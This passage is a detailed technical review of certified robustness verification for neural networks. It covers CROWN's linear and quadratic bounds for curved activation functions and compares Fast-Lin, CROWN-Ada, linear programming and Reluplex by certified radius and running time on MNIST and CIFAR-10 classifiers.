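- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the whole interval. The upper line is a tangent at any point between l and u, and the lower line is the chord.
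- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The upper line is the chord, and the lower line is a tangent.
- If l < 0 < u, the curve bends both ways. The upper line starts at the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), and touches the curve again at some d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

When l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the tangent point can be chosen freely. *Certified but Private*, which restates CROWN's rules to prove them in zero knowledge, uses the midpoint of the interval. This minimizes the area between the line and the curve, because the area under a line is its height at the midpoint times the width of the interval, and a valid upper line cannot be below the curve there.

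When the interval spans zero, the touching point of the upper line must satisfy

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no simple solution for these functions, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d lies beyond u, CROWN uses the chord instead. *Certified but Private* proves a lemma that explains why this is safe. A line from the left end of the curve to a point moving right along it gets steeper until the point reaches d, and then gets shallower. If u comes before d, the line to u is steeper than the line to any earlier point, so the curve stays below it.

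### The lines for tanh on [−1, 2]

The ends of the curve are tanh(−1) = −0.762 and tanh(2) = 0.964. The slope of tanh at d is 1 − tanh²(d), so the upper line must satisfy

(tanh(d) + 0.762) / (d + 1) = 1 − tanh²(d).

A binary search between 0 and 2 tries 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, and settles at d = 0.458. The slope there is 0.816. The same search on the other side finds that the lower line touches the curve at −0.770, with slope 0.582. Both points lie inside the interval, so neither line needs the chord:

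0.582·z − 0.199 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.816·z + 0.055.

These lines need to be checked at only a few points. *Certified but Private* shows that a rising line stays above an S-shaped curve on [l, u] if and only if it does so at both endpoints and at every point in the interval where the curve and the line have the same slope. There are at most two such points, one on each side of zero. For tanh, they are ±0.458 for the upper line and ±0.770 for the lower one.

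| z | Lower line | tanh(z) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.781 | −0.762 | −0.762 |
| −0.770 | −0.647 | −0.647 | −0.574 |
| −0.458 | −0.466 | −0.429 | −0.319 |
| 0.458 | 0.067 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 0.770 | 0.249 | 0.647 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.687 |

The lines are 0.02 apart at the left end and 0.72 apart at the right end, where tanh flattens but the upper line keeps rising. On the shorter interval [−1, 0.3], the touching point 0.458 is out of range, so the upper line becomes the chord, with slope 0.810.

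A binary search finds the touching point only approximately, and the resulting line is a valid upper bound only if the search stops on the correct side. The tangent at 0.5 has height −0.718 at z = −1, which is above the curve, so it is valid. The tangent at 0.25 has height −0.930 there, which is below the curve, so it is not. Any tangent point from 0.458 to 2 gives a valid upper line, and 0.5 leaves slightly less area than 0.458.

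Network A shows what the lines are worth. With tanh in place of ReLU, its margin is

g = tanh(x1 + x2 + 1) − tanh(x1 − x2) + 1.

At ε = 0.5 in the l-infinity norm, the input to the first neuron lies in [0, 2], and its lower line is the chord, 0.482·z1. The input to the second lies in [−1, 1]. Its left end is the same as in the example above, so the upper line is the same too. Backward substitution gives

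g ≥ −0.334·x1 + 1.298·x2 + 1.427 ≥ 0.611,

while the true minimum is 1. The largest radius CROWN certifies is about 0.815. The exact r0 is 0.5 + artanh(0.5), or about 1.049, so the certificate reaches 78% of it.

### Quadratic bounds

CROWN can also use a parabola instead of a line:

h(z) = η·z² + α·(z + β).

In a network with one hidden layer, the lower bound on the margin then contains the term w·η·z² for each neuron, where w is the neuron's weight in the margin. Since z is a linear function of x, the bound is convex in x if no product w·η is negative. Any local minimum over the ball is then a global minimum, so a simple descent method can find it. Without that condition, minimising the bound may be as hard as minimising the network's margin itself.

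The condition allows an upward-curving parabola below the activation function when w is positive, and a downward-curving parabola above it when w is negative. For a ReLU, only the lower parabola is useful. A downward-curving function that is at or above the ReLU at l and u is also at or above the chord between those points, so it cannot be a tighter upper bound than the chord. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a quadratic lower bound and a linear upper bound.

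One valid parabola for an undecided ReLU is

h(z) = z·(z − l) / (u − l),

which touches the ReLU at l, 0 and u. The area between them is (u² − u·|l| + l²)/6. This is less than the area left by CROWN-Ada's line when the longer side of the interval is less than twice the shorter one. For a lopsided interval such as [−0.25, 2.25], the parabola leaves 0.76 and the line only 0.03.

On the original network A, the first neuron gets this parabola and the second keeps its chord. For ε above 0.5, the smallest value of the lower bound is

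1.5 − 2ε − 1/(16ε),

which reaches zero at ε = 0.706. That beats CROWN-Ada (0.667) and Fast-Lin (0.683), but not the LP relaxation (0.75). No parabola can beat the LP relaxation with the same l and u, because the lower sides of the triangle are the ReLU itself.

The bound is no longer linear, so the dual norm does not give its minimum. Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which steps against the gradient and then moves any point that has left the ball back into it. A line search shortens steps that do not lower the value enough. At ε = 0.7 on network A, with steps of size 1 from x0, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.122, then 0.020, then 0.0115, and the true minimum is 0.0107. Zhang and colleagues found that a few iterations were usually enough.

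Unlike CROWN's search over slopes, this descent cannot safely be stopped early. An unfinished descent gives a value above the minimum, so the minimum may be negative even when that value is positive. Because the bound is convex, it lies above each of its tangent planes, and the dual norm gives a plane's lowest value in the ball, which is therefore a valid lower bound on the minimum. On network A, this lowest value is −0.006 after three steps but 0.006 after four, which certifies the radius.

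Zhang and colleagues reported results for CROWN-Quad only on small ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the parabola produces squares and products of the previous layer's outputs, and the sign rule gives no line to replace a product. They suggest stopping at that layer and letting its outputs vary independently within their ranges, which discards the dependence on the input, just as interval bounds do. They write that CROWN-Quad and CROWN-Ada gave the largest lower bounds on the small networks, presumably among the fast methods, since an exactly solved linear program over the triangles cannot do worse than either.

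### Radii and times for the three curved functions

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with each activation function to about the same accuracy as the ReLU networks. They left out sigmoid networks for CIFAR-10, which were much less accurate. The main text reports these average certified radii, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network and norm | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
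| MNIST 3 × [1024], l-1 | 3.002 (1.25 s) | 2.484 (1.61 s) | 2.942 (1.68 s) | 2.332 (1.70 s) |
| MNIST 3 × [1024], l-2 | 0.508 (1.26 s) | 0.273 (1.76 s) | 0.445 (1.61 s) | 0.303 (1.75 s) |
| MNIST 3 × [1024], l-infinity | 0.0258 (1.37 s) | 0.0118 (1.78 s) | 0.0212 (1.76 s) | 0.0136 (1.77 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048], l-1 | 0.912 (71.6 s) | 0.441 (89.8 s) | – | 0.462 (83.8 s) |
| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048], l-2 | 0.0525 (71.5 s) | 0.0254 (84.2 s) | – | 0.0252 (83.1 s) |
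| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048], l-infinity | 0.00114 (49.3 s) | 0.00055 (59.7 s) | – | 0.00055 (58.0 s) |

The CROWN paper puts the extra time for curved functions at about 20%. That fits the CIFAR-10 network, where the overhead is 16 to 25%, but the overhead on the MNIST network is 28 to 40%.

The MNIST rows disagree with the paper's appendix, which lists the tanh, sigmoid and arctan figures above under 4 × [1024], not 3 × [1024]. The CIFAR-10 rows agree. The mismatch is in both the conference version and the preprint.

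The running times suggest which label is wrong. These are the appendix's average times in seconds for l-infinity changes with random target classes.

| Label in the appendix | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [1024] | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| 3 × [1024] | 1.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 × [1024] | 3.57 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| 5 × [1024] | – | 3.51 | 4.41 | 3.74 |

If the labels were right, CROWN would be four times as fast on a three-layer tanh network as on a ReLU network of the same size, although tanh requires more work per neuron. The times are consistent if the labels for the curved functions are one layer too high. That would also explain the large jump between the first two rows of each column, since a second hidden layer adds 1,024 neurons that each need backward substitution. In 2026, *Certified but Private* timed CROWN on 4 × [1024] MNIST networks at 0.47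 seconds for sigmoid and 0.46 for tanh, against 0.44 for ReLU, so curved functions do not halve the running time.

The choice of label changes where ReLU ranks. These are the l-infinity radii under each reading.

| Depth and reading | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, labels one too high | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| 3 layers, labels right | 0.0258 | 0.0230 | 0.0325 | 0.0240 |
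| 4 layers, labels one too high | 0.0100 | 0.0073 | 0.0202 | 0.0077 |
| 4 layers, labels right | 0.0100 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |

ReLU ranks first or second with three layers, and second or last with four. Sigmoid is ahead of tanh and arctan in every row. Even in the more likely reading, the order changes with depth, with ReLU ahead at three layers and sigmoid ahead at four.

A ranking of activation functions would be doubtful even with correct labels. Each radius depends on the trained network as well as on the bounding lines, and the paper reports no attacks on the tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks, so a small radius could mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose.

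### Better lines for S-shaped functions

Later researchers looked for better lines than CROWN's, and by 2022 there were several competing definitions of a tight line for S-shaped functions. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) proposed a single definition, network-wise tightness. Judging lines by their effect on the whole network makes sense because the closest line was not the best one on network A. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) uses automated algorithm configuration, in which software searches for good settings of another program.

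Another approach is to optimise the lines during verification, as α-CROWN does with the ReLU's lower slope. This requires a formula that gives a valid line for every slope tried. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives one for the sigmoid by relating a tangent line's slope to its height. Its method, α-sig, gave slightly tighter bounds than α-CROWN in much less time, even though it started from loose interval bounds on the neurons' inputs. The paper names those interval bounds as the method's main limitation.

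*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (SLiR) extends the idea to almost any activation function f. It fixes a slope m and shifts the line up until it clears the curve:

b(m) = the largest value of f(z) − m·z for z in [l, u].

The line m·z + b(m) is then valid for every m, and the smallest value gives the lower line in the same way. For tanh, the largest value of tanh(z) − m·z can occur only at the two ends or at the two points where the curve has slope m. On [−1, 2] with m = 0.816, the left end and the point 0.458 both give 0.055, which reproduces CROWN's upper line. Steeper upper lines pass through the left end, and shallower ones touch the curve further to the right.

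Many current networks use functions such as GELU, Swish and Mish, for which no simple formula gives the points where the slope is m. Before searching over slopes, SLiR encloses such a function once between two sets of short straight pieces, using a limit on the function's slope to prove that the pieces enclose it. Each new slope then requires only a check at the ends of the pieces. Earlier methods based on sampling had to prove every candidate line valid from scratch, so searching over slopes took too much computation.

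SLiR verified up to 7.8 times more properties than existing methods. For the activation functions that SLiR and α-CROWN both support, SLiR uses 154 lines of code and α-CROWN uses 1,340. For GELU and tanh, SLiR's starting linear bounds were better than α-CROWN's hand-made ones.

### What current tools can bound

The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues lists tanh, sigmoid and GELU among the supported activation functions, along with exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, division, softmax and matrix multiplication. The verifier treats a model as a graph of these operations and needs a linear relaxation for each one. Between −π and π, the sine is convex below zero and concave above it, like tanh, so its rule has the same three cases, but unlike tanh it does not flatten out.

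Multiplying two variables requires planes instead of lines. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)·(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and expanding the product gives a lower plane:

x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The upper limits of x and y give another lower plane in the same way, and mixed limits give two upper planes. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also valid, so the weight can be optimised too.

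When the lines are still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the input region, which narrows the interval at each neuron and makes the lines for curved functions much tighter. For tanh on [−1, 2], CROWN's upper line is 0.723 above the curve at z = 2. If a split narrows the interval to [0.5, 2], the tangent at the midpoint is only 0.095 above the curve at z = 2.

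## The certified radii and how close they come to the truth

On network A, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN-Ada each certified at least two-thirds of the exact l-infinity radius. On trained networks, the fraction is smaller and falls quickly with depth.

### The networks, the images and the baselines

Weng and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two to seven layers of weights and up to 10,240 hidden neurons. For each size they tried several learning rates and weight decays (penalties on large weights) and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. They did not train for robustness. Zhang and colleagues then ran CROWN-Ada on the same trained networks, with the same 100 test images and random target classes, so the ReLU figures in the two papers are directly comparable.

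Both papers report radii against three target classes for each image: the runner-up (the class with the second-highest score), a random class, and the least likely class. Fast-Lin finds each of its radii with a binary search of at most 15 steps.

The two linear-programming baselines are LP-Full, which solves linear programs at every layer, and LP, which is faster because it solves them only at the output layer and takes the hidden neurons' bounds from Fast-Lin. The remaining certified baseline uses the product of the weight matrices' norms. CLEVER gives an uncertified estimate.

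The upper bounds come from attacks. Weng and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 3,000 steps in the l-2 and l-infinity norms, and EAD, which looks for small l-1 changes, for 2,000 steps. They also tried projected gradient descent in the l-infinity norm, but Carlini and Wagner's attack usually found smaller changes.

### What an average over 100 images hides

The main tables use random targets, which overstate the protection a user would get. A user needs a guarantee against every other label, and the nearest one is usually the runner-up. On the 3 × [1024] MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average l-infinity radius is 0.0222 against a random target, 0.0183 against the runner-up and 0.0181 against all targets at once. The random-target figure is therefore 23% higher than the all-target one.

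An average also hides how much the radii vary across images. Suppose one method certifies a radius of 0.06 for half of the images and nothing for the rest, while another certifies 0.03 for every image. Both average 0.03, but the first method covers only half of the images at that radius. Images with large radii also contribute the most to an average, so the ratio of two averages may not describe the fragile images well.

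Weng and colleagues skipped the images that a network misclassified. This matters little on MNIST, where the networks are right about 98% of the time, but fully connected networks usually misclassify a large share of CIFAR-10 images. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of more than twenty certification methods, avoids this problem by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that a method proves will keep their correct label within a fixed radius. A misclassified image therefore counts as a failure.

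### Small networks, where the exact distance is known

Reluplex and LP-Full were practical only on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. These are the average l-infinity distances there.

| Network | Target | Fast-Lin | LP-Full | Exact r0 | Attack | Exact ÷ Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [20] | runner-up | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 2.2 |
| 2 × [20] | random | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.5 |
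| 2 × [20] | least likely | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 2.6 |
| 3 × [20] | runner-up | 0.0158 | 0.0171 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 2.7 |
| 3 × [20] | random | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.0 |
| 3 × [20] | least likely | 0.0304 | 0.0326 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 3.4 |

Weng and colleagues describe the gap as "2-3X". That fits every row except the last. The ratio grows with both the number of layers and the distance to the target.

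Very little of this gap comes from Fast-Lin's choice of parallel lines. On the 3 × [20] network with random targets, Fast-Lin falls short of the exact value by 0.0453. LP-Full, which uses the full triangle for every neuron and solves a linear program for every bound, closes only 0.0017 of that gap. The rest comes from relaxing each neuron separately.

The table also shows that the attack's average is 4 to 6% above the exact value on the two-layer network and 7 to 19% above it on the three-layer one. With random targets, adding a layer lowered the exact distance by 12% but raised the attack's average slightly. An attack can therefore miss a loss of robustness of this size.

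In a network with one hidden layer, the dual norm already gives the hidden neurons' bounds exactly, so LP and LP-Full solve the same problem and should certify the same radius. They do for l-infinity changes, at 0.0319. But for l-2 changes with random targets, LP certifies 0.756 and LP-Full 0.918, and for l-1 changes they certify 4.27 and 4.68. The cause is unclear. Lyu and colleagues, who also used the Gurobi solver, found that linear programs did worse than CROWN in a few cases and suspected that the solver did not always reach the optimum. Fast-Lin's l-2 radii are 31 to 34% below LP-Full's on these small networks, the largest gap that Weng and colleagues report, and part of that gap may not come from the relaxations.

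### Against linear programming on larger networks

With 1,024 neurons per layer, only the faster LP baseline was feasible, and only up to three layers. The radii below are averages for random targets.

| Network and norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN-Ada | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [1024], l-infinity | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.0339 |
| 2 × [1024], l-2 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 0.752 |
| 2 × [1024], l-1 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.47 |
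| 3 × [1024], l-infinity | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.0243 |
| 3 × [1024], l-2 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| 3 × [1024], l-1 | 2.26 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.92 |

Fast-Lin's certified radii are about 9% smaller than the LP's for l-infinity changes and 11 to 16% smaller in the other two norms. They can never be larger, because both methods use the same hidden-layer bounds and the LP's triangle for each ReLU lies inside Fast-Lin's parallelogram.

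CROWN-Ada can certify larger radii than LP. On the two-layer network, the hidden bounds are exact, so LP gives the best radius the triangles allow, and CROWN-Ada comes within 1% of it for l-infinity changes. On the three-layer network, CROWN-Ada's radii are larger than LP's in all three norms, by 6% for l-infinity. This LP baseline builds its triangles in the second hidden layer from Fast-Lin's bounds, while CROWN-Ada computes its own. If CROWN-Ada's bounds are tighter, they can increase the radius more than solving the last step exactly does. LP-Full would probably give larger radii than CROWN-Ada, since it also optimises the hidden bounds.

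CROWN-Ada's advantage over Fast-Lin grows with depth. Across all norms and targets, its radii are 7.6 to 9.5% larger on the two-layer MNIST network, 15 to 17% larger on the three-layer one and 18 to 22% larger on the four-layer one. On the CIFAR-10 networks they are 21 to 28.4% larger.

### Against attacks, layer by layer

Beyond three layers, the only available check is the distance at which an attack succeeds. These are average l-infinity distances for random targets.

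| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN-Ada | CLEVER | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × [1024] | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.0708 | 0.129 | 3.9 |
| MNIST 3 × [1024] | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.0717 | 0.148 | 5.8 |
| MNIST 4 × [1024] | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.0793 | 0.130 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 5 × [2048] | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 | 11.1 |
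| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048] | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 7 × [1024] | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 0.0112 | 0.0218 | 12.9 |

The true distance lies between the CROWN-Ada column and the attack column. The attack value is about four times the CROWN-Ada value on the two-layer network, about six times on the three-layer network, and more than ten times on the networks with four or more layers.

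An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these numbers rescaled to a range of length 1. If these networks follow that convention, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. CROWN-Ada's average radius of 0.00169 on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network is then 0.43 of a level, and the attack needs 5.6 levels. A file cannot record a change smaller than one level, so a ball of that average radius around an image contains no other image that could be stored in the same format. The average radius on the other two CIFAR-10 networks is also below one level. On the MNIST networks, CROWN-Ada certifies 8.5, 6.6 and 2.5 levels.

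The gap between the certified radius and the distance an attack needs also depends on the target class. On the seven-layer network, the attack distance more than triples, from 0.0102 for the runner-up class to 0.0333 for the least likely class, while CROWN-Ada's radius grows by only a fifth, from 0.00148 to 0.00179. The attack distance is therefore 6.9 times the certified radius for the runner-up and 18.6 times for the least likely class. On the two-layer network, the attack distance grows by a factor of 2.0 and the radius by 1.7. The radius probably grows less on the deeper network because its bounds loosen very quickly once the ball reaches a certain size, so a larger margin at the original image adds little to the radius.

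### The l-1 and l-2 norms, where the older bounds sometimes win

The results for the deeper networks in the other two norms are less orderly. These are again averages for random targets.

| Network and norm | Norm product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN-Ada | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4 × [1024], l-2 | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.89 |
| MNIST 4 × [1024], l-1 | 0.0018 | 0.728 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 17.2 |
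| CIFAR-10 5 × [2048], l-2 | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.0765 | 0.0953 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 5 × [2048], l-1 | below 0.00001 | 0.320 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048], l-2 | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.0413 | 0.0525 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048], l-1 | below 0.00001 | 0.082 | 0.722 | 0.912 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10 7 × [1024], l-2 | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 7 × [1024], l-1 | below 0.00001 | 0.092 | 0.865 | 1.09 | 22.2 |

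On the two-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip has the largest l-1 radius of any certified method, 5.10 against 4.47 for the linear program (LP). Fast-Lip can exceed the LP radius because it bounds slopes instead of values, and it loses the least precision in this norm. Its l-1 radius is 131% of Fast-Lin's with two layers, but 87% with three, 46% with four and 11% with six or seven.

In the l-2 norm, the norm product certifies larger radii than Fast-Lip on both the four-layer MNIST network and the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. On the MNIST network it also beats Fast-Lin in one case, against the least likely class, where it certifies 0.237, compared with 0.207 for Fast-Lin and 0.251 for CROWN-Ada.

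The norm product also gives this network a larger radius than the 0.102 it gives the three-layer network, even though an extra layer multiplies another norm into the bound's denominator. The four-layer network must therefore have smaller weight norms or larger margins. The search over weight decays may explain this, since it could have chosen a different penalty for each network. Any comparison between depths in these tables mixes the effect of an extra layer with differences in training.

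### A fragile network or a loose bound

A small certified radius can mean that an adversarial example is close by or that the proof is weak. An attack that succeeds at a small distance proves that the network is fragile, but a failed attack doesn't settle which explanation is right.

CROWN-Ada's radius is 5.9 times smaller on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network than on the four-layer MNIST network. Nearly all of the difference is because the CIFAR-10 network is easier to fool. The distance the attack needs is also 6.0 times smaller on that network, so the bound is about equally loose on both.

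Within MNIST, by contrast, most of the fall in certified radius is probably due to looseness in the bounds. Between two layers and four, CROWN-Ada's radius falls by a factor of 3.4, while the distance the attack needs stays at 0.13 and CLEVER's estimate rises slightly. The attack may have missed some closer examples in the deeper network, as it did on the 3 × [20] network, but its error there was 19%, and an error large enough to explain a factor of 3.4 seems unlikely. Ranking the three MNIST networks by their certificates would put the four-layer network far behind the others for a reason that has little to do with its behaviour.

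Training can change the radius as much as the architecture does. Lyu and colleagues trained their own 6 × [2048] ReLU network on CIFAR-10, and CROWN certified an average l-infinity radius of 0.0092 on it, eight times the 0.00114 that Zhang and colleagues reported for a network of the same size. The l-2 radii differ by a factor of seven. Some of this could come from different images, targets or pixel scaling, but the comparison suggests that a network's size alone doesn't determine its radius.

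### Networks trained to resist attacks

Weng and colleagues also tested two defences on MNIST. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's class probabilities, softened by a factor called the temperature, here 100. Adversarial training replaces the training images with adversarial examples, here generated by 10 steps of projected gradient descent within an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Adversarial training reduced test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.3% on the three-layer network and from 98.6% to 98.1% on the four-layer one. Fast-Lin's average l-infinity radii are as follows.

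| Network | Training | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × [1024] | ordinary | 0.0183 | 0.0221 | 0.0243 |
| 3 × [1024] | distillation | 0.0272 | 0.0383 | 0.0497 |
| 3 × [1024] | adversarial | 0.147 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| 4 × [1024] | ordinary | 0.0072 | 0.0082 | 0.0090 |
| 4 × [1024] | distillation | 0.0156 | 0.0205 | 0.0237 |
| 4 × [1024] | adversarial | 0.0958 | 0.112 | 0.129 |

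With random targets, adversarial training multiplied the radius by 7.8 on the three-layer network and by 13.6 on the four-layer one. Distillation multiplied it by 1.7 and 2.5.

A larger certificate does not prove that a defence worked, because the training may only have made the network easier to certify. Comparing the certificate with attack results on the ordinary networks is a stronger test. With random targets, the attack on the ordinary three-layer network succeeded at an average distance of 0.148, and the certified average after adversarial training is 0.173. The first number is an upper bound on the ordinary network's average true distance, and the second is a lower bound on the adversarially trained network's. The average true distance must therefore have grown, provided that the two averages cover comparable images. The same holds for the other two targets.

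On the four-layer network, this argument works only for the runner-up target, where the certified radius is 0.0958 and the attack broke the ordinary network at 0.0864. For the random and least likely targets, the certified radius is smaller than the attack distance on the ordinary network. The certified radii for distillation are all well below the corresponding attack distances, so its radius of 0.038 on the three-layer network doesn't show whether distillation made the network more robust.

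Weng and colleagues describe Fast-Lin's bounds as close to the intended guarantee of 0.3. That seems generous, since the average bound for random targets is 58% of that target on the three-layer network and 37% on the four-layer one. The true distances to the nearest adversarial examples may be much nearer to 0.3. A network can be robust even when its certificate is weak, as with the adversarially trained MNIST network on which CROWN verified almost nothing at that radius and Beta-CROWN later succeeded.

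### Independent comparisons

The researchers who designed these methods also ran most of the comparisons so far. Lyu and colleagues share an author with both 2018 papers, and Wang and colleagues include a lead author of CROWN. The survey by Li and colleagues is a more independent check. In it, LP-Full's radii are usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact ones. The ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 on the small MNIST networks fall within that range.

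The survey also ranks the methods by tightness, partly from its own benchmark and partly from published theory. Lipschitz bounds for ordinary networks are the loosest, followed by intervals and then zonotopes, the family that includes DeepZ. Fast-Lin and CROWN come next, tied with Wong and Kolter's dual bound. Linear programming is tighter, and semidefinite programs and relaxations that treat several neurons together are tighter still. Fast-Lip's l-1 result on the two-layer network is an exception to this order, but CROWN-Ada only appears to beat the faster LP baseline. The survey's ranking of the linear methods assumes that they share the same hidden bounds.

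In the benchmark, exact verifiers did best on small networks. On larger ones they were too slow, and most other approaches certified almost none of the images, so linear relaxations usually did best. They still certified far fewer images than the upper limit set by attacks.

Linear relaxations can certify useful radii for some networks with more than ten layers, although Li and colleagues say they cannot. Lyu and colleagues used CROWN to obtain an average l-infinity radius of 0.0183 on an MNIST network with 20 layers of 20 neurons, nearly twice CROWN's radius on the much wider four-layer network of the 2018 papers. Li and colleagues' claim may still hold for wide networks, where many more neurons are undecided.

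By 2022, according to the survey, exact methods could handle ordinarily trained networks with up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers. The MNIST networks in the 2018 depth comparison have between 1,024 and 3,072 hidden neurons, so exact values should be able to replace the attack column for at least some of them, though possibly only at small radii.

The largest improvements have come from training networks for the verifier that will check them. A survey by Li and colleagues found that a network trained with one kind of bound often gets a poor certificate when checked with another. For networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and CROWN bounds, those two bounds certified a high share of images while other verifiers failed. The survey's leaderboard reports certified accuracy for l-infinity changes, using peer-reviewed results up to August 2022.

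| Dataset and radius | Best result | Best result with bounds of the Fast-Lin and CROWN family |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.20% | 92.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.06% | 33.38% |

On MNIST, the linear bounds are within a quarter of a percentage point of the best method. The 68.2% for CIFAR-10 comes from randomised smoothing, which certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier, and only with high probability. The best deterministic result at that radius is 60.5%. The best result at 8/255 uses layers with a known Lipschitz constant.

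The largest CIFAR-10 radius in this table, 8/255, is about 19 times CROWN-Ada's average on the seven-layer network from 2018. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because 8/255 is a radius that 40% of test images reach, while CROWN-Ada's figure is an average over correctly classified images. Li and colleagues put the limit for MNIST at 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniform grey.

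## Running time against Reluplex and linear programming

On the small networks where Reluplex could find the exact distances, Fast-Lin certified distances less than half as large. It is faster, though, by an amount that depends on the method it replaces and the size of the network.

### Counting the multiplications

To bound the n neurons of one layer, Fast-Lin carries a matrix with n rows back to the input. When every layer has n neurons, each step multiplies that matrix by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n³ multiplications. Layer k needs k − 1 such products, and the algorithm must bound every hidden layer before it can bound the margin. The total for m layers therefore grows as m²n³, the same count that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN.

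Weng and colleagues compare the work to running the network forward, which is accurate for a batch of n inputs but not for one image. On the 4 × [1024] MNIST network, one forward run takes about 2.9 million multiplications, while checking a single radius takes about 2.7 billion, over 900 times as many. Nearly all of these multiplications go into bounding hidden neurons. The last pass, from the margin back to the input, carries a single row, so it needs no more multiplications than a forward run.

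The next table lists this count alongside Fast-Lin's measured times for l-infinity changes and random targets. Each measurement covers a search over at most 15 radii.

| Network | Multiplications per radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 × [1024] | 0.8 billion | 1.12 s |
| MNIST 4 × [1024] | 2.7 billion | 2.25 s |
| CIFAR-10 7 × [1024] | 27 billion | 10.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 5 × [2048] | 64 billion | 26.2 s |
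| CIFAR-10 6 × [2048] | 103 billion | 37.0 s |

For the CIFAR-10 networks, running time is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications. The 5 × [2048] network needs 2.4 times as many multiplications as the 7 × [1024] network and took 2.5 times as long. Width matters more than depth, so the network with the most layers needs the least computation of the three. The time per multiplication was two to four times as long on the MNIST networks, probably because other work, such as checking signs, makes up more of the total when the matrices are small.

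At each radius, the LP baseline solves one linear program, and LP-Full solves that one plus two more for each hidden neuron. Both take polynomial time, whereas the number of cases Reluplex checks can double with each undecided neuron.

### Twenty neurons per layer

Weng and colleagues ran every method on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. They wrote Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip in Python with NumPy and Numba, and solved the linear programs with Gurobi, a highly optimised commercial solver. If anything, these conditions probably favour the baselines, because Python is slow outside its matrix libraries and Numba would have run Fast-Lin on several cores without the single-thread limit.

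These are the average times per image on the smallest MNIST networks, for l-infinity changes and random targets.

| Method | Result | 2 × [20] | 3 × [20] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | certified radius | 3.25 ms | 6.12 ms |
| Fast-Lip | certified radius | 5.53 ms | 5.23 ms |
| LP | certified radius | 234 ms | 291 ms |
| LP-Full | certified radius | 1.93 s | 7.16 s |
| Reluplex | exact distance | 38 s | 11.6 hours |

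Adding a layer of 20 neurons doubled Fast-Lin's running time and multiplied Reluplex's by about 1,100. For the runner-up and least likely targets, Reluplex's time grew by a factor of about 126, to 4.7 and 12.6 hours respectively. At these averages, Reluplex would take about 120 days of processor time for 100 images with three targets each, on a network with 40 hidden neurons.

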